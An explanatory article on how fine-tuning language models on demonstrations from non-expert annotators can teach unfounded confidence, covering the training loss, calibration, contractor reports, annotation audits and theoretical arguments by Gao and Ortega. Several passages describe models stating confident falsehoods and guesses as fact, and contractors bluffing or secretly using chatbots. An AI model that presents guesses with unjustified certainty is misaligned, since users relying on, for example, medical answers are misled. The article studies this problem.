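# Training language models on answers written by people who do not master the subject

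## How demonstrations are written and what fine-tuning learns from them

Chatbots learn part of their behaviour by imitating example answers. Developers collect prompts, ask paid contractors or volunteers to write a good answer to each one, and train a language model to reproduce the answers. A prompt paired with such an answer is a *demonstration*, and the person who writes the answer is the *demonstrator*. An *annotator* is anyone who produces training data by hand, including people who only rate answers. Some demonstrators write on subjects they do not master, and researchers disagree about what a model learns from their answers.

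Suppose a contractor without medical training receives the prompt "My father is about to start vincristine. What should we watch for?" Vincristine is a chemotherapy drug whose best-known serious side effect is nerve damage, but the contractor has never heard of it. They might write about the kidneys from a vague memory that cancer drugs can harm them, paraphrase a hospital leaflet, or admit that they do not know and refer the family to the oncologist. In each case, the training set contains only the prompt and the finished text. This example is invented, but Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* describes a similar rule for contractors who rated the chatbot's answers, requiring them to review responses on subjects they did not specialize in.

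### The stages of training

Training starts with a *base model*, which has only learnt to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

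The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model continues to predict the next word, now on demonstrations, until it answers questions the way the examples do. SFT is a form of *behaviour cloning*, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour. Developers usually do not train the model to predict the words of the prompt, so it learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

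In preference training, the next stage, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the classic version, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score each answer. The gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and if one is 2 points higher, the rater chooses it about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its own answers score higher. A shortcut called direct preference optimization trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) replaces the reward model. Such a verifier can check the answer to a sum but is of little use for a paragraph of medical advice.

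All training after the base model is called *post-training*. SFT, an earlier stage, trains the model to make a supplied text, such as the contractor's answer, more probable, word by word. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model produces its own answer and receives a score for the whole, which may be bad, whereas SFT has no equivalent of a bad score for a demonstration.

The share of SFT data written by people has fallen steeply. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe preceded ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 SFT examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million, mostly written by other models. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human demonstrators therefore matter most for the early chatbots and for the hardest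 problems in current data, where writers are also likeliest to lack mastery of the subject. Lambert also says that models can recover from some noise in the SFT data if further training stages follow, so an effect measured right after SFT may be smaller in the released chatbot.

### What the training loss measures

SFT works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each target word, given the prompt and the words before it:

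$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

In practice developers divide the sum by the number of words, which changes the scale and nothing else for a single answer. A word that the model already expected adds almost nothing to the loss, and a word that it thought improbable adds a lot. Suppose that the contractor wrote "Vincristine clearly damages the kidneys", and that the model starts out with these (invented) probabilities:

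| Target word | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vincristine | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| clearly | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| damages | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| kidneys | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Total | | 6.32 |

Doubling the probability of either "kidneys" or "clearly" lowers the total loss by 0.69, because the formula treats words of fact and words of tone the same way. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) confirms that standard SFT gives every token equal weight. The formula also doesn't take into account whether the answer is true. If the contractor had written "nerves", and the model had given that word the same probability of 0.10, the loss would still be 6.32 and training would act just as strongly to raise the word's probability. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to one, making "clearly" more likely also makes alternatives such as "may" less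 likely.

Because fine-tuning gives every word equal weight, the parts of a demonstration that take up the most words get the most training. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured this on questions about housing law, where each demonstration states an answer and cites the statute. The citations took up 81% of the loss weight and the answers 5%. After standard SFT on 1,176 such facts, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters picked the right citation from ten candidates 99% of the time, up from 58%. Its score for telling the possible answers apart, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.56 to 0.65. Legal citations are unusually long and are themselves facts, so the experiment does not directly test tone. It does show that a model can master the supporting material that recurs across demonstrations while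 learning rather little about the answers themselves.

An assured tone can run through nearly all the demonstrations, whatever their subject, whereas a particular fact, such as a side effect of vincristine, might come up in only one out of ten thousand. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, accordingly treat a factual demonstration as two signals. It requires the model to produce certain claims, and it also shapes when the model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it presents the claims. Any information about whether a claim deserves confidence has to come from outside the demonstration. To make SFT take account of factual risk, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, had to label the sentences of each answer for that risk and add a second term to the loss.

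### Hallucination and calibration

A *hallucination*, in the broad sense, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The broad sense covers both falsehoods about the world and statements that a supplied text does not support, and either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet on vincristine that mentions nerve damage and constipation, and asks for a summary. A summary that adds hair loss is unfaithful to the leaflet, although vincristine does cause hair loss. If the leaflet contained a misprint and the model repeated it, the summary would be faithful but false. The demonstrator's lack of medical knowledge matters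 mainly for falsehoods about the world, since a careful layperson can summarise a leaflet tolerably well. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly distinguishes text-grounded requests, whose answers should rest on a supplied text, from knowledge-seeking ones, which the model has to answer from what it has stored.

Studies define hallucination differently. Becker and colleagues count claims that contradict real-world facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This excludes errors that the base model already made, even if the fine-tuned model repeats them confidently. Hallucination rates from the two studies therefore cannot be compared.

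*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% on each of 100 questions. It is well calibrated on those questions if about 80 of the answers are correct, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are. A second model that also gets 60 right, but gives each answer a probability of 60%, is perfectly calibrated though no more accurate than the overconfident one. Kalai and colleagues use a looser condition in their mathematics. They take all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text. They point out that a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would pass this test without any knowledge of the language.

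A model's probabilities don't have to match the confidence its wording conveys. A model might give "nerves" a probability of 0.4, with the rest scattered over other organs, and still write "Vincristine clearly damages the nerves". The probability of "clearly" measures only how likely the model is to write that word at that point, not how likely the sentence is to be true. Specific answers also convey confidence, even without an adverb. Kalai and colleagues contrast an exact date with "Sometime in autumn". Calibration therefore needs to be measured separately in probabilities and in wording, and SFT on confidently worded answers could damage calibration in wording while leaving much of the calibration in probabilities intact.

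### Two gaps in knowledge

The contractor has difficulty with vincristine because of limited knowledge of the subject. A writer's knowledge can also differ widely from the model's, even when the writer is an expert. For example, an oncologist may state a correct fact that the base model never learned.

To measure the gap between what a writer knows and what a model knows, researchers need a test of the model's knowledge, and they usually question it repeatedly. Becker and colleagues split first answers from OpenAssistant 1, a crowd-sourced collection, into single claims. For each claim that depended on knowledge, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that implied it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. By this test, a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters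 knew 79% of these claims, so it lacked the knowledge for roughly a fifth of the claims that the demonstrations would train it to make. A larger model would presumably do better. The test does not measure how much the writers knew.

Crossing the two kinds of ignorance gives four cases:

| Demonstrator | Model | What the demonstration contains | What imitation would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Knows the answer | A correct answer, stated with assurance | To bring out stored knowledge and state it plainly; the tone fits |
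| Knows the answer | Does not know it | A correct answer that the model could not have given | Either this one fact, or a habit of giving specific answers without a basis for them |
| Does not know the answer | Knows the answer | A wrong guess, a vague answer or an admission of ignorance | To put a falsehood in place of something it had right, or to hedge and decline where it could have answered |
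| Does not know the answer | Does not know it | A wrong guess, a vague answer or an admission of ignorance | From a guess, a falsehood and the habit of guessing; from an admission, a fitting "I don't know" |

The two cases with a knowledgeable demonstrator come from Goldberg, restating an argument about hidden information from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Goldberg regards memorising the single fact as harmless but not very useful, because developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions, and here the model would learn to make things up. Whether models generalise this way has to be tested by experiment. The cases with an ignorant demonstrator follow by the same reasoning, but depend heavily on how the person handles their ignorance. If they admit it, the model learns *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Even then, the model would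 be copying the limits of the writer's knowledge, which match the limits of its own only by luck.

The table has no row for the contractor who looks the answer up. Such a contractor might know nothing about vincristine, read a hospital leaflet, and correctly write that the drug can damage the nerves. The writer now knows the subject well enough for that sentence. The training data includes the prompt and the answer but not the search, so the model receives the same demonstration it would if an oncologist had written the answer from memory or the contractor had guessed correctly. If the leaflet's details are obscure, looking them up may widen the gap between what the writer knows and what the model knows, and so may hiring the oncologist. Better-informed writers make the training data more accurate, but they do not make the model any more likely to be able to support what it learns to assert.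 Putting the leaflet in the prompt would help, because the question would then be text-grounded in Goldberg's sense.

The same difficulty remains when a stronger model writes the answers instead of a contractor. Goldberg observed that a base model trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models probably knows a different set of facts from its teacher. It would learn to make up facts that only the teacher knew, and might also learn to abstain from questions that it could answer but the teacher could not.

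Most experiments vary what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. The fine-tuning studies that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises compare facts that are new to the model with facts it already had, or widely known facts with obscure ones. Kaplan and colleagues drew short questions and answers from Wikipedia data and trained models either on facts that the models always got right or on an equal mixture of those and facts that they never got right, 8,000 of each. This design isolates the effect of new facts well, but the answers came from a database, so there was no demonstrator who could be ignorant, bluff or look something up. Part of the reason researchers rarely vary the demonstrator's knowledge is probably practical. They can question a model thousands of times about what it knows, but the people who wrote a training set have usually left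 no record of what they knew at the time.

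## Reports and studies of who writes the answers and how much they know

Few records show what annotators knew, so the evidence about them is indirect. Journalists have interviewed contractors, developers have described whom they hired, and researchers have tested people in similar jobs. Much of this evidence is about raters, with little about demonstrators. SFT trains the model directly on a demonstrator's mistakes, whereas a rater's mistake may never affect the model.

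### What contractors have told journalists

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, spoke to six contract workers on Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, and saw some of their instructions. Such workers came from outsourcing companies, including Appen and Accenture, and could earn as little as $14 an hour. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without special expertise, and had only three minutes for some tasks. One example in the instructions concerned the evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters could use what they knew or a quick web search to spot misleading content, and did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. Giving 1983 instead of 1988 as the year of the film *Moonwalker* counted as a minor mistake in an answer about who Michael Jackson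 was. A quick search is enough to check a release date, but it helps less when a rater does not know which figures in an answer about lisinopril need checking.

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. It also disputed their account of an automated system that flagged them for working too slowly.

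Alba also reports that Accenture staff on the Bard project wrote replies to prompts themselves and had to submit as many creative responses as they could each day. A worker might write a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style one day and debug computer code the next. These replies look like demonstrations, but a poem about dragons needs no specialist knowledge, and Alba gives no example of the same staff writing medical or legal advice.

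In December 2024 TechCrunch saw new guidance for workers at GlobalLogic, another outsourcing company, who rated Gemini's answers. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidance said "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip prompts with large parts missing and harmful material that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the prompt to someone better. A Google spokesperson answered that the change would not necessarily affect accuracy, since raters without the expertise can still comment on things like formatting.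 The added note is useful because it records that the annotator did not master the subject.

The Guardian described similar work in September 2025. Tangermann relates in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that one rater felt pressure to work faster while handling topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just received that diagnosis sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing". If she was rewriting answers rather than scoring them, and Google trained on the rewritten text, she was in effect a demonstrator.

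Google's position has hardly changed over these three reports. It has said that ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. That could be true even if Google used the ratings to train a reward model, since one could fairly call their effect on the chatbot indirect. It could also be true if Google used them only to choose between finished versions of a chatbot, in which case no rater's mistake would enter the training data. Google's 2023 reply to Alba described the ratings as feedback "to improve these models", which fits either use. None of these statements covers answers that people wrote for the chatbot, as the Accenture staff did.

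The interviews come from a small number of workers who chose to talk to a reporter, most of them anonymously. They show that people without the relevant training handled medical and legal prompts, but not how often this happened. The written instructions are better evidence of scale, since a rule against skipping applies to everyone who works under it. Even a complete set of instructions would not show how many raters made mistakes, and finding out how those mistakes affect a model would take a training experiment.

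### How developers choose their writers

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes in unusual detail the people who wrote its example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The researchers selected them partly by comparing applicants' judgements with their own about which texts were sensitive and which of several answers was best. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and asked for which cultural groups applicants felt able to recognise sensitive speech. An applicant with good judgement and tact could pass without any knowledge of medicine or law. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 17 had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

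OpenAssistant 1 drew on more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote prompts and answers and rated one another's work. They didn't have to prove any expertise. Volunteers lost no pay by skipping a hard question, so they may have bluffed less than contractors with a quota, but this is a guess about their motives. The Christian Science Monitor reported that some people recruited to work on Google's chatbot described their strengths in general terms, such as being able to tell a story, teach a difficult pupil and find information. Being able to find information could matter a great deal for prompts outside a contractor's own field.

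By 2025 and 2026 developers were paying more for credentials. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people such as doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write and judge answers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a Mercor spokesperson as saying that the company hires its experts for their "expertise and judgement". But a credential helps only if the contractor receives prompts from the field it covers. GlobalLogic's old rule let a doctor pass on a question about law, but its new rule required the doctor to rate whatever part of it they understood.

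Matching people to subjects takes time and effort. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) built POLLUX, a test of how well language models write in Russian, and set up ten panels of specialists in fields including law, science, journalism and programming. The specialists wrote 2,100 prompts from scratch and could not consult the internet or printed sources. A prompt of ordinary length took them two hours on average, for which they earned about $21. That is much longer than a three-minute deadline for rating an answer, although writing an original prompt is a different task.

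### What a non-specialist can find out

A search engine would probably be enough for the vincristine prompt, but the questions in GPQA were meant to be much harder to look up. Rein and colleagues had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search would not easily answer, then tested two groups of people on them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting errors that the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

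Each question has four options, so pure guessing gives 25%. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The expected score is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 34% corresponds to $k = 0.12$ and a score of 65% to $k = 0.53$. By this rough estimate, outsiders worked out about one answer in eight with half an hour of searching, while specialists knew about half. The true shares are probably lower for both groups, because people can often rule out one or two options. A demonstrator has no options to choose from and would presumably do even worse.

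These percentages do not apply to ordinary prompts, because the question writers tried to write questions that people could not answer by searching. GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that developers quote most often, is even less representative, because it contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection creates part of the gap between the two groups on Diamond. GPQA does show that for some questions neither intelligence nor a search engine makes up for a lack of training in the field.

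GPT-4 answered 39% of GPQA's Diamond questions correctly when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. On such questions, a writer from outside the field now probably knows less than the model that would be trained to imitate the answer. The outsiders in GPQA only chose among options, so we can't tell what tone they would have used in written answers, and someone who gets one answer in three right might hedge in every sentence.

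Martynov and colleagues come closer to the task of a demonstrator, because their specialists scored whole written answers. They gave each answer marks from 0 to 2 on a range of criteria and did the same for answers by people. These are some of the average marks:

| Task | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation between English and Russian | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Problem solving | 1.70 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
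| Explaining a concept | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Giving advice | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Recommendations | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Average over all tasks with a mark | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.53 |

The averages are almost equal, but the gaps on some kinds of task are large. People did far better at translation and problem solving, while the models, both from 2024, did better at advice and recommendations. A person's demonstration of how to give advice could therefore be worse than what a model would have written unaided. The marks combine accuracy with style and many other qualities, so a low mark for advice doesn't necessarily mean that people got their facts wrong.

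Neither GPQA nor POLLUX isolates the effect of a writer's knowledge on a written answer. To do that, a study would need to have specialists and non-specialists answer the same open questions under the same deadline, and have other specialists mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The markers would need to score correctness and expressed confidence separately, since the worry is that unskilled demonstrators may express confidence that doesn't match the correctness of their answers.

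### Errors in answers that specialists wrote

Specialists also get things wrong, and the best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions and answers from specialists around the world and estimated that expert reviewers disagreed with the given answer on 15.4% of the questions overall and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. When they used only one reviewer per question in that group, the disagreement rose to 25%. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects mistakes by reviewers, and one specialist's verdict on another's answer is a fairly noisy measurement.

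The research organisation FutureHouse obtained a higher figure, concluding that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions or shows them to be misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes part of the problem to reviewers spending only a few minutes on each question and not having to verify the answer in full. The Bard raters were in a similar position, except that these reviewers were experts.

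In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with outside specialists, language models and a final round of expert review. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. About half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass at the first attempt had fully valid final answers. Many corrections concerned an ambiguous question, a formatting fault or the worked solution that accompanies each answer.

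The worked solutions may be more relevant to training than the final answers, because a demonstration for a hard problem usually includes the reasoning. Within the group that did not pass, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the final answers and 66% of the worked solutions in mathematics to be wrong. The figures for biology and medicine were 38% and 66%. A specialist can evidently reach a correct result and still explain it wrongly. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not decide whether the solution was correct in about three quarters of cases.

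One of the corrected errors concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original answer was less than always, because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers for the two runs. In theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1, and Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to that. Whoever wrote the original clearly knew the subject but mixed a practical detail into a theoretical question. A non-specialist is unlikely to have made this mistake or to have caught it in review.

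The audit also has a category for incorrect reasoning expressed with unjustified certainty. In each of the five subjects for which Zhai and colleagues break down the faults in the solutions, the most common fault was missing information or formatting that changes the meaning, rather than unjustified certainty. This is slight evidence against the idea that specialists' errors are typically bluffs, although a reviewer who had to pick out a fault in a solution might well notice a missing step before the tone.

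The error rates from these audits are hard to apply to training data for two reasons. First, Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass that filter, because a model that answers it correctly counts as having failed. Routine demonstrations do not go through such a filter and should contain fewer errors. Second, Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the official answer as one sign of a problem, so models were bound to do better on the corrected questions. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on those whose wording or answer had changed. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested.

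Wrong official answers also distort measurements of calibration. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 63 to 28 without any change to the model. A chatbot's measured overconfidence on a test written by specialists therefore partly reflects how often the specialists were wrong.

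### Errors that raters overlook

A developer could tolerate some ignorant demonstrators if reviewers caught their mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether crowd workers can do this. The workers, all native English speakers with perfect records on the recruitment platform Prolific, judged summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Most of the texts came from language models, which the researchers had secretly told to write in different styles, such as cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or assertively, as if they were very knowledgeable. The workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

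| Style of the answer | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The workers' figure was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, a fifth for answers in no special style and about a tenth for assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer statements that could be false. This helps to explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why crowd workers reported more.

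The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each of five styles, which included simple and complex language. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. A more serious worry is that the researchers knew what they were looking for and were not specialists in every topic, so their count is only an estimate of the true error rate.

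The instructions asked crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at 60 pence for a pair of answers and a typical wage of a little over £13 an hour, they would have spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time a reader has to rely largely on impressions. Hosking and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they showed workers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the change of prompt did not affect whether its statements were true.

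A separate group of workers gave the answers overall marks from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the mark more than any other fault, while a factual error lowered it much less. Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher marks, with a correlation of 0.68. If reviewers of demonstrations judge in the same way, a contractor who knows nothing about vincristine and wants a good mark has a reason to guess in a confident tone rather than refer the family to the oncologist. Reviewers would then correct or reject cautious errors more often than confident ones. Hosking and colleagues studied texts written by models, not demonstrations written by people, so this remains an inference. Trained reviewers with more time would presumably do better, and the researchers suggest using a selected and trained group.

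### Contractors who use chatbots

Since late 2022, contractors who cannot answer a prompt have been able to ask a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) measured how common chatbot use was among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid $1 for a summary of a medical abstract and received 46 usable summaries in about June 2023. To detect chatbot text, they trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an earlier study and summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It was right on 99% of test examples. By the classifier's estimate, 46% of the workers' summaries were more likely than not to be machine-written, and 33% were at least 98% likely to be.

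Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the result. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the stricter version of the classifier labeled all five human-written. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labeled 10 machine-written. With only 46 summaries in total, even the stricter estimate is compatible with a true share anywhere from 20% to 45%.

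Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar numbers in a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then divided another 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging this. With no restriction, an estimated 28% used a model. Asking workers directly not to use one and showing the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy the text, reduced the estimate to 16%. Workers' own statements were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 who had worked implausibly fast or pasted in fragments of the ChatGPT website admitted using a model.

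The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the abstracts, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they also resembled each other more. A developer who bans chatbots may therefore get more varied but less complete answers. The direct request did lower the keyword score, even among summaries that the classifier labeled as human.

Summarising is text-grounded in Goldberg's sense, because the worker has the abstract on the screen. The two studies therefore measure chatbot use to save effort more than chatbot use to fill gaps in knowledge. A contractor answering a medical question without a source text has both reasons to ask a chatbot, so the share could be higher there, but neither study tested that. The figures also date from mid-2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than now.

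Contractors with credentials also use AI. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects through outside companies, and two said employers had dismissed workers for using AI. One called it the surest way to lose the job and said companies had caught a great many people in a group of thousands. According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts forbid using language models and that it removes an expert as soon as it confirms that they have used one.

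It is hard to confirm that a contractor used AI. The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use automatic detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and contractors told Cox that reviewers look for repetitive words, characteristic punctuation and very fast work. A careful contractor can avoid all three by editing the text and waiting before submitting it. Dismissals therefore include only the people who were caught and do not show what share of contractors used AI. Much of the work Cox describes also consisted of rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers rather than writing new ones.

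A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Hiring people with credentials does not prevent this, nor does it guarantee that they write the answers themselves. If an oncologist pastes in a chatbot's answer about vincristine, the developer's records will still list a qualified author.

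## The theoretical argument that imitation teaches unfounded confidence

In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that behaviour cloning produces unfounded confidence whenever the demonstrator knows something the model does not. The argument also applies to accurate demonstrations, such as an oncologist's correct answer about vincristine.

### Copying someone who knows more

Gao assumes that a demonstrator writing an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ uses hidden information $h$ that is not in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the date of a battle, $h$ might be what the demonstrator remembers from a history course.

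The next premise is that training shows the model only $x$ and $y$. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the probability that a demonstrator would write it, averaged over everything the demonstrator might know:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Here $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability of the hidden information given the prompt alone. Gao writes it as $P(h)$, which equals $P(h \mid x)$ if the prompt contains no information about $h$.

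Drawing answers from this average produces them in the same proportions as picking a value of $h$ at random, according to its probability, and then answering the way a demonstrator who knew that value would. The network need not actually work this way.

The last premise is that people who know a date usually state it without hedging. A perfect imitator therefore states a date without hedging too, even though it is guessing.

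Suppose that a model gives three possible dates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that these probabilities are calibrated, and that demonstrators always state a date without hedging. If the chatbot samples its answer, it gives each date as often as its probability indicates. The chance that the date it gives is the true one is then

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

The chatbot gives the right date 46% of the time but always sounds certain. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since the dates it gives have an average probability of 0.46 and 46% of them are right. If readers take a statement without qualification to mean certainty, the wording is overconfident by 54 percentage points. If the chatbot always gave the most likely date, its accuracy would rise to 60%, but its wording would not change.

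Gao's example was an assistant that can ask questions. A demonstrator with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. A model with less common sense would learn to ask just as rarely and guess instead. Gao thought the worst part was that a developer who leaves an important detail out of the prompt gets no warning. Putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt would solve the problem in theory, but too much of that knowledge is implicit for this to be practical.

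The hidden advantage can also be a skill. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit without the skill will use one too rarely, even though both are given the same sum.

The same derivation implies that a model that knows more than its demonstrators can learn to answer worse than it could. Suppose that a base model would name the right side effect of a drug 95% of the time. Only half of the contractors know it, while 30% name the same wrong one and 20% say that they do not know. A model that imitated them perfectly would be right only half the time. Gao considered this direction generally less dangerous, though it wastes effort and may lead people to underestimate a model. But Gao was thinking of an agent that gathers information and then ignores it, and a false answer about a drug could do more harm. A single model could be overconfident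 in fields where its demonstrators know more than it does and also fail to use its knowledge in fields where they know less.

A contractor who bluffs adds a separate problem, because the contractor's confidence, unlike the oncologist's, is unfounded even before the model copies it.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes a perfect imitator with unlimited data. A real model sees several thousand demonstrations and has to generalise to new questions. If the demonstrations flatly state dates the model has already stored, it could learn either "state a date" or "state the date you have stored", because both rules fit the demonstrations equally well. Gao counted prediction of human text as behaviour cloning on a huge scale, and cited the falsehoods of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that the problem was real. They are weak evidence about demonstrations in particular, because a base model can also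 state falsehoods for other reasons.

### How a guess becomes evidence for itself

A chatbot predicts each word from the text so far, including its own words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, showed how this can make a model confident in its own guess. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from recordings of the expert but cannot see where the prize is, so it reasonably opens each box with probability 1/2. If it chooses box 1, the probability that the prize is there is still 1/2, but the model predicts the prize with certainty because the expert in the recordings always found the prize after choosing box 1.

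The expert's choice carries information about the prize, while the model's own choice carries none. The notation $do(a)$, from the theory of causation, marks a choice that somebody made without access to the hidden information:

$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \text{expert chose 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid do(\text{choose 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion, and they use a gambling machine with five arms to show that it can persist despite contrary evidence. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one other arm, to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six. The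 odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. In three runs of 20 pulls, a model that updated this way settled on a wrong arm twice, while a model that treated its pulls as its own found the best arm in all three.

A chatbot would do the equivalent if it wrote "Vincristine damages the kidneys" as a guess and then continued as if someone with a reason to name the kidneys had written it. It might go on to recommend regular kidney tests. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the visible text reveals most of the hidden information, as it should when the user pastes in a leaflet. They expect more harm when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more. Their report contains no experiment on a language model, and its example of a chatbot that keeps contradicting a customer about a menu is imaginary.

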